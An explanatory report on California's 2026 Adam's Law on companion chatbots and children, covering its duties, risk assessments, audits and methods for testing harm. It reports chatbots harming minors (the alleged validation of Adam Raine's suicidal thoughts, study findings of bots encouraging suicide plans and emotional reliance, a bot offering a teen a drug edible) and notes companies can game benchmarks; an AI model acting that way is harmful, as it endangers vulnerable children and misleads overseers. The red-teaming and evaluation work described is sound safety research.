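# Child safety audits and risk assessments under California's Adam's Law

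## What Adam's Law requires and whom it covers

Adam's Law is a California statute on the safety of children who use companion chatbots, which are AI systems that converse in a human-like way and can become something like a friend to the user. Its formal designation is Senate Bill 1119 (SB 1119), Chapter 190 of the Statutes of 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, along with a dozen other bills on children's safety online (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that let children use such chatbots must assess the dangers before release and build in many protections. The larger companies must also pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance systems.

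Senator Steve Padilla and Assemblymembers Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks authored the bill. It passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Padilla's office. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, supported it. Trade associations had opposed earlier versions, and the wording changed substantially over the summer of 2026, so descriptions from before September are unreliable. The bill-tracking service GovBuddy has the enacted text under the title *SB 1119* (2026).

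### Adam Raine and the law of 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Rancho Santa Margarita, California, died by suicide in April 2025. He had discussed his suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, which ArcaMax described as a "general purpose chatbot". His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that over several months ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from seeking his family's help and gave him advice on methods. The bill's authors wrote of "coaching by ChatGPT" as fact, but the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), presents the same account as an allegation.

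California passed its first companion chatbot law, SB 243, a few months after his death. Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise believe the chatbot is human. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Both duties apply to users of every age. For minors, the operator must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content.

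Those three duties were limited because they applied only to a user whom the operator "knows" to be a minor, so a company that never found out its users' ages had little to do. The rule on sexual content covered images, as well as statements that directly told a minor to engage in sexual conduct, but it left out much written role-play. According to a Senate floor analysis in the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an earlier version of the bill also required third-party audits, but the Assembly removed that requirement.

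On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter companion bill, AB 1064, for which Adam Raine's parents had campaigned. AB 1064 would have kept minors from using any companion chatbot foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or having sexually explicit conversations with them. Newsom feared that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use of companion chatbots. In the veto message, which the California Legislature's *AB 1064* analysis reprints, he promised to work with lawmakers "to develop a bill next year" that would build on SB 243. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that had sponsored AB 1064, proposed a ballot measure instead. They halted it after child safety and technology policy groups objected to its content and to OpenAI's part in writing it. SB 1119 adopted much of the measure's framework.

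There was also a practical reason to replace SB 243's rules for minors instead of adding to them. TechNet, a technology trade association, complained to the Assembly committee that operators would face two sets of rules for the same conversation: a break reminder every three hours under one law, "periodic" notices under the other, and different legal definitions of forbidden sexual material. The committee's staff suggested aligning the two laws. The enacted version deletes SB 243's three duties toward known minors and keeps the rest. TechNet's complaint still partly applies, because an operator with child users must follow SB 243's suicide protocol for everyone and a separate, more detailed crisis protocol for children.

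### Whom the law covers

Adam's Law borrows its definition of a companion chatbot from SB 243. The term means an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions. Three kinds of product fall outside:

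- bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and similar work
- video-game characters that keep to the subject of the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct
- stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke an emotional response

A general-purpose assistant can meet this definition because the test is what a system can do, whatever its maker calls it. The exclusion for business and technical tools covers only bots with no other use, so it does not exempt a product that people also use for company. The Assembly committee's staff wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini "can also be companion chatbots", noting that many such systems speak in the first person, use emotional language and recall earlier chats. TechNet read the definition the same way and objected that time limits designed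 for companionship apps would also bind a productivity assistant that a 17-year-old uses for schoolwork.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, are slightly more cautious and expect the law to cover "some" general-purpose chatbots, those that can recall a user's past interactions and meet social needs when prompted. On that reading, an assistant with no memory between sessions has the strongest case for exemption. Switching memory off only for children would probably not be enough, because the system would still be capable of remembering. The broad reading also fits the law's origin, because a statute limited to apps sold as companions would not have covered the product that Adam Raine used.

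An operator is a person, which in law includes a company, that makes a companion chatbot available to a user in California. The law does not cover colleges and universities that offer a chatbot only for educational settings, or organisations that provide one only to their own staff. A child is anyone under 18.

Most duties apply only to operators that allow children to use their chatbot. An operator that bars children must still establish its users' ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it does not need a risk assessment or an audit. The law lets an operator either determine each user's age or treat every user as a child. If it treats every user as a child, the restrictive default settings stay in place unless it has actual knowledge that the user is an adult.

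For a company that chooses to determine ages, the main tool is a signal created by AB 1043, another 2025 statute announced in the same package as SB 243 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The operating system collects the user's age at account setup and sends apps an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over (Eichen and Leong). When no signal can settle a user's age, as often happens when people open a chatbot in a web browser, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user is not a minor, which is the standard in California's 2024 social media law. The Attorney General's proposed regulations under that law would allow facial age estimation and government identification, among other methods, but not a user's bare statement of age.

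The last definition, covered harm, sets the scope of the risk assessment. The harm must result from the child's use of the chatbot and belong to one of four kinds:

- reasonably foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to a reasonable child
- a highly offensive intrusion on privacy rights that state or federal law protects
- adverse discrimination in violation of state or federal law

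A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that three of these follow familiar legal standards, but that the psychological one is nearly impossible to apply because children differ so much in development and resilience. The objection has some merit, because the law does not specify whether "a reasonable child" is 8 or 17, but the legislature kept the wording.

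### The duties that assessments and audits check

The protections themselves take up most of the statute. An operator that admits children owes the following:

- Age assurance: it determines users' ages or applies the children's protections to everyone.
- A crisis protocol: it keeps a documented procedure to reduce the risk that the chatbot will promote suicide or self-harm to a child, and refers children promptly to crisis services.
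- Default settings that only a parent can change: the chatbot does not carry memories from one conversation into the next and sends no push notifications. A single session lasts at most an hour, and a day's use at most two. For users of 16 and 17 the limits on memory are somewhat looser.
- Barred chatbot behaviours: it takes reasonable measures to prevent 14 kinds of conduct. They include encouraging self-harm, drug use or disordered eating; sexual material; claiming to be human or conscious; simulating romantic interest; encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support; excessive flattery; and telling the child to conceal use of the chatbot.
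- Advertising and data limits: it does not target advertisements using personal information from the child's chats, and does not sell personal information that it gathers through the chatbot. Labelled advertisements that match an interest the child expresses in the current session remain lawful.
- A published child safety policy: it describes on its website, in general terms, how the chatbot's design prevents covered harms and how the company meets the other duties.

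Operators must also remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI, give the public a way to report incidents, and test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

Once an operator determines that a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, it must do at least one of two things: notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, provided that this does not risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct route to the 988 crisis line or an equivalent. This is looser than the rule Lecher described, under which an operator must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The enacted text requires the operator to tell a parent, where practicable, only when it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator must then also keep the relevant records for at least three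 years.

Some of these duties are far easier to verify than others. Anyone with a test account can confirm that a session ends after an hour. But it takes judgement to decide whether praise is "disproportionate to the context" or whether a measure against it is "reasonable", and the statute sets no threshold for either.

Public prosecutors can enforce the whole chapter, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over violations of the rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, barred behaviours and related safeguards and notices. The chapter does not let families sue over a missing risk assessment or a skipped audit, which leaves enforcement of those two requirements to public prosecutors.

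### Two instruments and their calendar

Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, the operator itself assesses the risk of the covered harms, documents its methods and results, and takes measures that reasonably mitigate the risks it has found. The timing depends on these releases, although GovBuddy's summary of the law still calls the assessment annual.

The statute defines the child safety audit as an independent third party's assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs in order to comply. Internal controls are the policies, checks and assigned responsibilities a company uses to make sure it meets its obligations. The risk assessment covers the chatbot and what it might do to a child, while the audit covers whether the company's safeguards, including the risk assessment, exist and operate. An auditor could therefore find a company's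 procedures in good order without independently measuring how often its chatbot flatters or misleads a 13-year-old.

Audits also start later and apply to fewer companies. Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are exempt from them until 2032. A separate 2026 act, AB 1405, governs who may conduct the audits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 September 2026 | Newsom signs Adam's Law |
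| 1 January 2027 | The law takes effect; SB 243's three duties toward known minors end |
| 1 July 2027 | Most duties begin, including risk assessments, crisis protocols, default settings, barred behaviours, and advertising and data limits |
| 1 January 2028 | Deadline for operators' first tests of their safety features with children and parents, and for the Attorney General to open a public complaint channel |
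| 1 January 2029 | Deadline for the first audits of chatbots already available to the public |

The repeal of SB 243's rules for minors has no delayed date, so it takes effect with the rest of the act on 1 January 2027, but the sections that replace those rules do not start until 1 July. The age assurance section also takes effect in January, although its alternative of treating every user as a child refers to protections that will not yet be in operation. For those six months, children will keep the safeguards that SB 243 gives to users of all ages, but they will have neither SB 243's three-hour break reminder nor the new one-hour session limit.

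## The risk assessment an operator must make before release

From 1 July 2027, section 21812(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires an operator that admits children to complete a risk assessment before it makes "a new or substantially modified companion chatbot" available to users in California. No state agency approves the result, and the section sets no pass mark. An operator that finds a serious risk may still release the chatbot if it first takes reasonable measures against that risk and documents them.

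### What the document must contain

The assessment covers the "design, configuration, and operation" of the chatbot with respect to child users. This is broader than testing the underlying language model, the trained system that generates the replies. The same model can be harmless in a homework helper and risky in a character written to be a lonely teenager's best friend, so the operator has to examine the product as children will use it.

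The operator must summarise the results of "any evaluation of each covered harm". An evaluation is an organised test of how the chatbot behaves, such as sending it hundreds of messages written as if by a distressed 14-year-old and scoring the answers. The better reading is that the operator must evaluate all four covered harms, because the assessment has to be "comprehensive" and the summary has to address "each" harm. However, an operator that never tested for discrimination, for example, could argue that the word "any" means it has no results to summarise.

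The operator must also give a high-level description of its methods, which includes:

- citations to the public benchmarks and relevant research that it consulted in developing its evaluations
- a description of any evaluations that do not rely on public benchmarks or, if it relied on public benchmarks alone, a justification for doing nothing else
- a description of any child safety organisation, expert or researcher that it consulted in developing new methods

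A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a scoring method. One written for chatbots in general may not test the feature that makes a particular chatbot risky, so it is reasonable to require a justification from an operator that ran nothing else. But the section does not specify what makes a justification adequate. An operator that uses only private tests must describe them, but does not have to explain why it left out public benchmarks, which would make it easier to compare chatbots from different companies. The clause on experts is weaker still, because it requires an operator to describe any consultation with experts but does not require it to consult them.

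An earlier draft of the bill, from April, listed factors for the assessment, including the likelihood of harm, differences between age groups and known vulnerabilities, according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's staff analysis, *Companion Chatbots* (2026). Without that list, an operator can report one set of results for all "child users" and never separate 9-year-olds from 17-year-olds.

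Psychological harm will probably be the hardest of the four to evaluate. A covered harm must be "caused by the child's use" of the chatbot, but test conversations show only what the chatbot writes, not how months of such conversations affect a child. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) reports little scientific evidence yet for general causal links between design features and emotional harm, although a growing body of work finds that chatbot use is associated with such harm. Operators do not need proof of causation, however, because the statute defines a child safety risk as a "reasonably foreseeable" risk of a covered harm, and a harm can be foreseeable before its cause is proved.

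### The duty to mitigate

After identifying the risks, the operator must take and document measures that "reasonably mitigate" them. The operator must do this before release, so a promise to fix a problem in a later update is not enough. "Reasonably" implies that some risk may remain, but the section does not specify how much.

The duty covers only risks that the assessment identifies, which gives a cynical operator a reason not to look hard. A separate clause adds to that reason by requiring operators to give child users "protective design features reasonably related to identified child safety risks". A child who suffers actual harm from a violation of that clause can sue. Families cannot sue over a missing assessment, but an operator that records a risk and does nothing about it may give them evidence for a claim under that clause.

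An operator also takes a risk if it avoids looking for problems. Public prosecutors can seek penalties if its assessment is too thin to be "comprehensive", and the ban on 14 behaviours applies whether or not the operator's tests found them. In *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*, a commentary on the law, Brinsa (2026) expects the launch paperwork to become part of an operator's defence if a regulator or a family later argues that it ignored a foreseeable danger. The strength of that defence would depend on the quality of the operator's tests.

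### Why the assessment is not annual

According to TechSpot's *California bans addictive social media features for children under 16* (2026), the governor's office said the new protections include the nation's first "annual risk assessments for companion chatbots". The enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, does not require annual risk assessments. The only recurring deadline in section 21812 is for testing, every two years, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features.

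The press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, an author of the bill, places the assessments "before the release of a new or substantially modified companion chatbot" and does not call them annual. The official digest of the chaptered law, which CalMatters (2026) reprints, gives the same trigger, as does the TechSpot article a few paragraphs further down. The word "annual" probably comes from the April draft, which required yearly assessments. Brinsa also notes that people talked of annual assessments while the bill was moving through the legislature.

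An operator that replaces its model in February, adds voice conversations in June and introduces a memory feature in October would probably need three assessments that year. It needs no new assessment for as long as its chatbot stays materially unchanged.

The enacted rule does not require a new assessment just because researchers publish a worrying study, younger children start to use the chatbot, or complaints arrive through the incident reporting channel. An annual review would have caught such changes even if the product stayed the same. But it could come eleven months after a dangerous feature reached children, while the enacted rule applies before release, when the operator can still redesign or drop the feature. For products that change every few weeks, the enacted rule is probably stricter.

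The requirement to assess risks before release could also delay urgent repairs, because a safety fix can itself materially change a chatbot's behaviour and the section has no exception for emergencies. An operator that discovers its chatbot gives children dangerous advice about fasting could block the topic at once and argue that such a narrow change is not material. It would be much harder to make that argument about replacing the faulty model.

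### What counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that "materially changes" a chatbot's "functionality or performance". The statute does not define "materially" or direct any agency to define it by regulation, so operators will have to decide for themselves which updates qualify, at some financial risk. The penalty for negligently releasing an unassessed version is up to $5,000 per affected child. The statute does not define "affected" either, but if it includes every child who used the version, the penalty for a release to 100,000 children in California could reach $500 million.

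Replacing the underlying model is the clearest case, since every reply then comes from a different system. Smaller adjustments to the same model are harder to classify. Brinsa suggests that even tuning a chatbot to be warmer could trigger an assessment. That seems right, because warmth bears directly on several barred behaviours, including flattery and encouraging emotional reliance. Many operators rent their models from another company. If the supplier changes the model, the chatbot's performance may change too, and the duty to assess falls on the operator. These operators would be wise to have their contracts require advance notice of model changes.

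A system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator gives the model before each conversation. Editing it requires no new software and may take only a minute, but it can turn a neutral assistant into a jealous companion. The legal test concerns the effect of an update, so the size of the edit should not matter. Giving the model a new personality would meet the test, but correcting the telephone number for a crisis line would not.

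A new memory feature almost certainly qualifies, because it lets the chatbot do something it could not do before. A parent who switches on an existing memory feature for one child is changing a setting, so the operator has not released anything new.

The definition does not limit material changes to those that affect child safety, and another part of the statute counts against reading it that way. An operator subject to the audit rules needs an extra audit before a substantial modification only if the risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. The legislature therefore seems to have expected that some substantial modifications would leave that risk unchanged. On this reading, an operator that believes an update is safe must still do the assessment to find out whether it is.

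The definition is poorly suited to gradual change. It refers to "a" new version or update, so ten small updates could each fall below the threshold but together produce a very different chatbot. A careful operator would compare each release with the last version it assessed rather than with the previous release, although the statute does not clearly require this.

### Chatbots already on the market

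On the plain wording, a chatbot that is already available on 1 July 2027 needs no assessment until it is first substantially modified, because it is not new on that date. The words "new or substantially modified" would have no effect if, as one could argue, an operator "makes available" its chatbot every day that it keeps the service running.

The audit rules support the same reading. They set a deadline of 1 January 2029 that applies to existing chatbots, so the legislature could have set one for risk assessments too, but it did not. According to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary, the April draft did include such a deadline and would have required operators to complete their obligations by 1 July 2027. In the enacted version, that date is only when the section begins to apply.

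The gap may be small, because the law will force many operators to modify their chatbots. For a companionship app, the session limits, memory restrictions and measures against simulated romance are surely material changes to its functionality. An operator that releases them in July needs an assessment first, but one that releases them in June does not, because section 21812 does not yet apply. Operators thus have a reason to make the required changes early, which is good for children, but also a reason to release other large updates before the deadline.

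It is similarly unclear whether a chatbot that previously barred children counts as new when its operator opens it to 16-year-olds. But the operator would have to add the children's default settings and notices, and those changes would probably trigger an assessment.

### Two shortcuts

The operator may complete a single assessment for a "comparable set" of chatbots, but the statute does not define "comparable". The same chatbot offered under two brand names would surely qualify. A platform with hundreds of characters is a harder case. The characters may share a model and safety filters, but an assessment of one that plays a chemistry tutor would reveal little about one that plays a boyfriend. The sensible test is whether the chatbots pose similar risks to children. An operator that groups them more loosely will find it difficult to call the assessment comprehensive.

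An operator may also reuse an assessment "conducted for the purposes of compliance with another law" if it has "a substantially similar scope and effect". A data protection assessment that examined only how the company handles personal information would not qualify, because it would omit three of the four covered harms. A voluntary safety report does not qualify either, however thorough, because it was not made to comply with another law. The operator can still use the report's tests when it writes the assessment that California requires.

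### Who sees the assessment

The statute does not require an operator to publish its risk assessment or file it with the state. The public sees the child safety policy, which does not have to include test results. The Attorney General's express power to request documents "for cause" covers audit reports but does not mention risk assessments. An investigation or a lawsuit could still reveal one.

Auditors are the main outside readers of the risk assessment. An audited operator must give its auditor all the documentation that the audit reasonably requires, and must keep it while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterward. Operators below the revenue threshold are exempt from these rules until 2032. Until then, a smaller company must still write a risk assessment, but it may be the only one to read it, and no clause specifies how long it must keep the document.

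### A worked example

Marlow is a fictional company whose companion chatbot is open to teenagers. In late 2027, it wants the chatbot to remember earlier conversations with users aged 16 and 17. The operating system's age signal separates these users from younger children. Because memory is new functionality, Marlow must finish its risk assessment before any user in California receives the feature. The statute has no exception for small trials.

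Adam's Law lets an operator turn on persistent memory by default for 16- and 17-year-olds only if the operator has effective guardrails against memory weakening its other safety measures. These can be controls that stop the chatbot from recalling or extending conversations on high-risk topics, or technical controls backed by research, such as limits on long exchanges. Storing old chats for a teenager to reopen does not count as persistent memory unless the operator uses them to build a lasting profile.

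Marlow begins with published work. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, lists memory among the features that create relationship-like engagement and put minors at risk. The report involved tests of Replika, Character AI and Snapchat's My AI. Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions* reports that 24% of teenagers who use AI companions have shared personal or private information with them, such as their real name, location or secrets. Marlow therefore expects memory to affect attachment and privacy most. The public benchmarks it consults cover only single conversations, so it writes its own tests, in which a tester plays the same teenager over many sessions.

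| Required element | Marlow's draft |
|---|---|
| Results: physical or financial harm | Testers mentioned self-harm or skipped meals, then returned a week later with an unrelated question. The chatbot revived the subject in a harmful way in 36 of 300 trials. |
| Results: psychological or emotional harm | In 200 simulated friendships of 20 sessions each, the chatbot encouraged emotional reliance in 18% with memory on and 7% with memory off. |
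| Results: privacy intrusion | The chatbot stored a home address or a friend's full name in 90 of 300 trials, and a sibling with the same device could draw it out. |
| Results: discrimination | Testers asked 500 questions about study and work after telling the chatbot their ethnicity or disability. Reviewers found no consistent difference in the answers. |
| Public benchmarks and research | Two benchmarks on self-harm and dangerous advice, the BEUC report and the survey figure from Common Sense Media. |
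| Other evaluations | A description of the multi-session tests. Marlow owes no justification, because it did not rely on public benchmarks alone. |
| Experts consulted | A psychologist who treats adolescents reviewed the test scripts and the scoring rules. |
| Mitigations | The memory discards anything about self-harm, eating or sex, and never keeps addresses or other people's names. Marlow also tunes the model to stop it appealing to its shared history with the user. |

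Marlow then repeats the tests with these measures in place. Harmful recall falls from 36 trials to 3, and storage of addresses and names falls from 90 trials to 2. Encouragement of emotional reliance falls from 18% to 10%, which is still above the 7% Marlow measured without memory.

Whether that mitigation is reasonable is open to argument, because the statute sets no figure for it. Marlow can point out that it removed 8 of the 11 percentage points that memory had added. A prosecutor could reply that the company already had a version without the added risk and chose to replace it. Because encouraging emotional reliance is a barred behaviour, the family of a teenager who came to actual harm could also sue. Marlow's 10% figure might then be used as evidence that the company took care, because it tested and improved its product, or that it knew about the risk when it released the product.

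If Marlow goes ahead, it must update its child safety policy to describe the new default setting. Parents who read it would learn in general terms how Marlow handles memory for 16- and 17-year-olds, but Marlow would not have to tell them about the 10%.

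## How harm to children can be tested

The percentages that the fictional Marlow could show a prosecutor are only as reliable as the tests that produced them. Adam's Law requires operators to cite the public benchmarks they consult, but it does not prescribe a testing method. An operator or auditor can use scripted questions, simulated conversations, expert testers and records of real chats. Evidence of how the chats affect children is more limited. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, reports that much of what is known comes from short-term studies and companies' own disclosures.

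### Scripted questions

The simplest test sends a chatbot a fixed question and scores its single reply. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) uses 299 test items to check whether models refuse requests unsuitable for children. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 prompts for two age groups, 7 to 12 and 13 to 17, but draws them from collections built around adults. *CAREBench* (2026) is meant to correct this weakness with 500 prompts about earlier warning signs, including replies that deepen a child's emotional dependence.

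*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger set of tests on 47 models. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age appropriateness (a correlation of −0.48, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). This is a difficulty for companionship apps, which depend on being engaging.

Scripted tests give every chatbot the same words, so the results are easy to compare, and an operator can cheaply rerun the tests after each update. But a company can learn to pass them, and Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments* warns that a company can raise its benchmark score without eliminating the underlying harm. Testers also can't learn much from a single reply about how a chatbot will behave in a friendship that lasts for months.

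### Simulated conversations

In a simulated conversation, the tester has a second AI model play the child instead of sending the chatbot a fixed question. The tester gives this model a persona, a written description of the child's age, circumstances and manner, and the model responds to whatever the chatbot writes. Cautious models play this role poorly, so Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had to screen candidates for refusals, disclaimers and a tendency to redirect the conversation to a helpline. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google has since superseded.

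The largest study of this kind is *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the testing company Vals AI and Stanford University. Twelve clinicians helped design the test, including its 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17. Whenever a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager, who might agree to tell a parent in one copy and refuse in another. They ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots and scored them on 22 criteria.

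The overall failure rate was 43.3%. It fell to 24.9% when the researchers added an instruction that the user was a teenager and that safety came first. A chatbot failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any version of that scenario, so these rates are not shares of conversations. Without the instruction, rates ranged from 14.0% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 62.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The instruction cut failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Even with the instruction, chatbots failed the criterion against diagnosing mental health conditions 60% of the time, and attempted diagnosis is one of the 14 barred behaviours.

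Mock and colleagues connected directly to the underlying models, but the law concerns finished products. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the public versions of chatbots. The study, by a Singaporean government agency and the research organisation FAR.AI, covered 960 conversations about suicide, each 20 turns long. Two of the six personas were teenagers. An AI judge counted harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or encouraging a suicide plan.

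| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The "Best Friend" character did almost as badly as the bullying one, so the choice of a bullying character does not by itself explain the bad result. For the teenage personas who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful behaviours per conversation and the general chatbots averaged 4.2.

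Grok detected the crisis in 85% of its conversations but still behaved harmfully in most of them. Mock and colleagues found something similar when they examined the reasoning some models write before replying. Replies failed in 66% of cases when the reasoning did not identify the risk, and in 58% when it identified the risk but did not plan everything the situation required. An operator that tests only whether its chatbot detects distress may therefore miss harmful behaviour.

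These results go out of date quickly. All four general-purpose models in the Singaporean study now have successors, and Mock and colleagues tested some of them: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7. An operator cannot assume that a successor is safer. Herlin's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety and the Results are Concerning* reports that on the KORA benchmark, which covers 25 kinds of risk, GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2, and Gemini 3 models scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all of these too.

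Herlin also found that scores rose by 26 points on average when the tester told the model it was talking to a child of a particular age. Since operators under Adam's Law will often know a user's age bracket, a test that leaves this out could make a compliant product look worse than it is.

### Expert testers

Red-teaming means asking people to try to make a system fail. Common Sense Media's researchers pose as teenagers who range from curious to vulnerable to provocative. Where possible, they use accounts registered to minors with the protections switched on, and they often repeat a prompt because a chatbot can answer it differently each time. They then rate the product on a five-level scale from "minimal" to "unacceptable" risk, based on how likely each harm is and how serious it would be. A severe harm counts as high risk even if it is unlikely.

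In 2025 Common Sense Media assessed Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other AI companions with experts from Stanford's Brainstorm Lab. It concluded that such companions pose "unacceptable risks" to under-18s and that under-18s should not use them, according to *New report finds AI companion chatbots ‘failing the most basic tests of child safety’*. Common Sense Media acknowledges that the ratings are expert judgements. Some of its institute's funding comes from companies whose products it rates.

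Human testers are good at finding failures that nobody thought to write a test for. In one investigation that Mock and colleagues cite, adults used Character.AI accounts registered as belonging to children aged 12 to 15, and a bot offered a marijuana edible to a tester posing as a 15-year-old. This kind of finding shows that a failure can happen, but not how often.

### Who scores the replies

Clinicians are the obvious judges of a reply about suicide, but they are expensive and slow. Reading 30,000 conversations at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. Large studies therefore use another AI model as the judge and compare a small sample of its scores with those of clinicians.

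Mock and colleagues asked ten clinicians to score 30 conversations, with three clinicians scoring each one. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the clinicians' majority on 91% of 612 decisions. This figure overstates the agreement because most of the decisions were that a criterion did not apply. On the 58 decisions where both the judge and the majority scored a reply, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The clinicians' agreement with one another was only 0.55, so some of the judge's disagreement with them comes from how hard the replies are to score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was also one of the 18 chatbots in the study, so it graded its own conversations.

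The Singaporean study has weaker support on this point. Six experts reviewed the written definitions that its judge applied, but that review did not check the judge's scores. Only four accepted the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most in the companion apps when the simulated user moved from suicidal thoughts to a plan. Liao and colleagues revised the definitions after the review.

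Several automated judges can agree with one another and still be wrong, because they can make the same mistakes. Cohere Labs' *Talking to a 4-Year-Old* reports agreement of up to 0.71 among five automated judges on a children's benchmark in 23 languages, but an operator would still need to compare the judges' assessments with people's.

### Why long conversations are harder to test

In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* quotes the company's example, in which ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then much later give an answer that violates its safeguards. A test that checked only the first reply would miss the later failure.

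A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so one bad answer can make the next more likely. If a teenager could respond in three ways at each of 20 turns, there would be about 3.5 billion possible conversations. Testers can try only a few, and which ones they choose affects how many failures they find. When the simulated teenager in Mock and colleagues' study pushed back against a refusal, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the teen-safety instruction and by 9.9 points with it.

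Younger children's conversations deteriorate too. In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) simulated children aged 7 to 11 and found that reply quality dropped by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale.

Twenty exchanges is still short, because a child who writes once a minute could have 60 before reaching the one-hour session limit. A 16-year-old may also be able to reopen the same conversation the next day. In *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most*, KORA tested finished apps with short conversations, and it warns that such conversations miss a bond that builds over weeks.

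Some dangers become visible only across separate conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry serious warning signs from one chat to another. OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 50% in its tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% across multiple conversations. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so readers cannot tell how many responses are still unsafe.

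In the text that CalMatters reprints, the law's default limits on memory allow such notes, because the definition of persistent memory excludes information "necessary to ensure the child's safety." An operator that uses this exception should test the chatbot with the notes switched on, since children will use that version.

### Records of real use

Usage logs are stored records of actual conversations, so testing with them doesn't depend on whether a model can convincingly imitate a child. They can also show how common a situation is. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm, and the same share showed signs of emotional dependence. With roughly 800 million users, each share came to about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder.

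Reviewing chat logs can reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single reply. The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, six times as often as he did.

But logs also have gaps. An automated filter misses signs it doesn't recognise, and a child who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or come to harm. A new chatbot has no logs when its operator assesses the risks. For an update, the operator could use records from the previous version. A June 2026 draft of the bill would have required assessments to consider "empirical data from actual use", according to the Assembly privacy committee's analysis, but the enacted text omits this requirement.

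Outside researchers cannot test for these harms on their own because only the companies hold the records. Herlin asks the companies to share anonymised data so that others can study when distress appears and how reliance on AI develops, but Adam's Law does not require this. The law does let an operator use a child's personal information as needed to protect users' safety, so privacy is not a good excuse for an operator's failure to examine its own logs.

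### How many conversations are enough

A good test score does not prove that children can safely use a chatbot alone. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) gives this warning about its own test of 13 models.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply in 1 conversation in 10,000. Each test conversation has a 0.9999 chance of missing the problem, so the chance that *n* independent conversations all miss it is 0.9999<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance does not fall below 5% until *n* reaches 29,956, so a tester needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick estimate of the number needed.

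| How often the harmful reply occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
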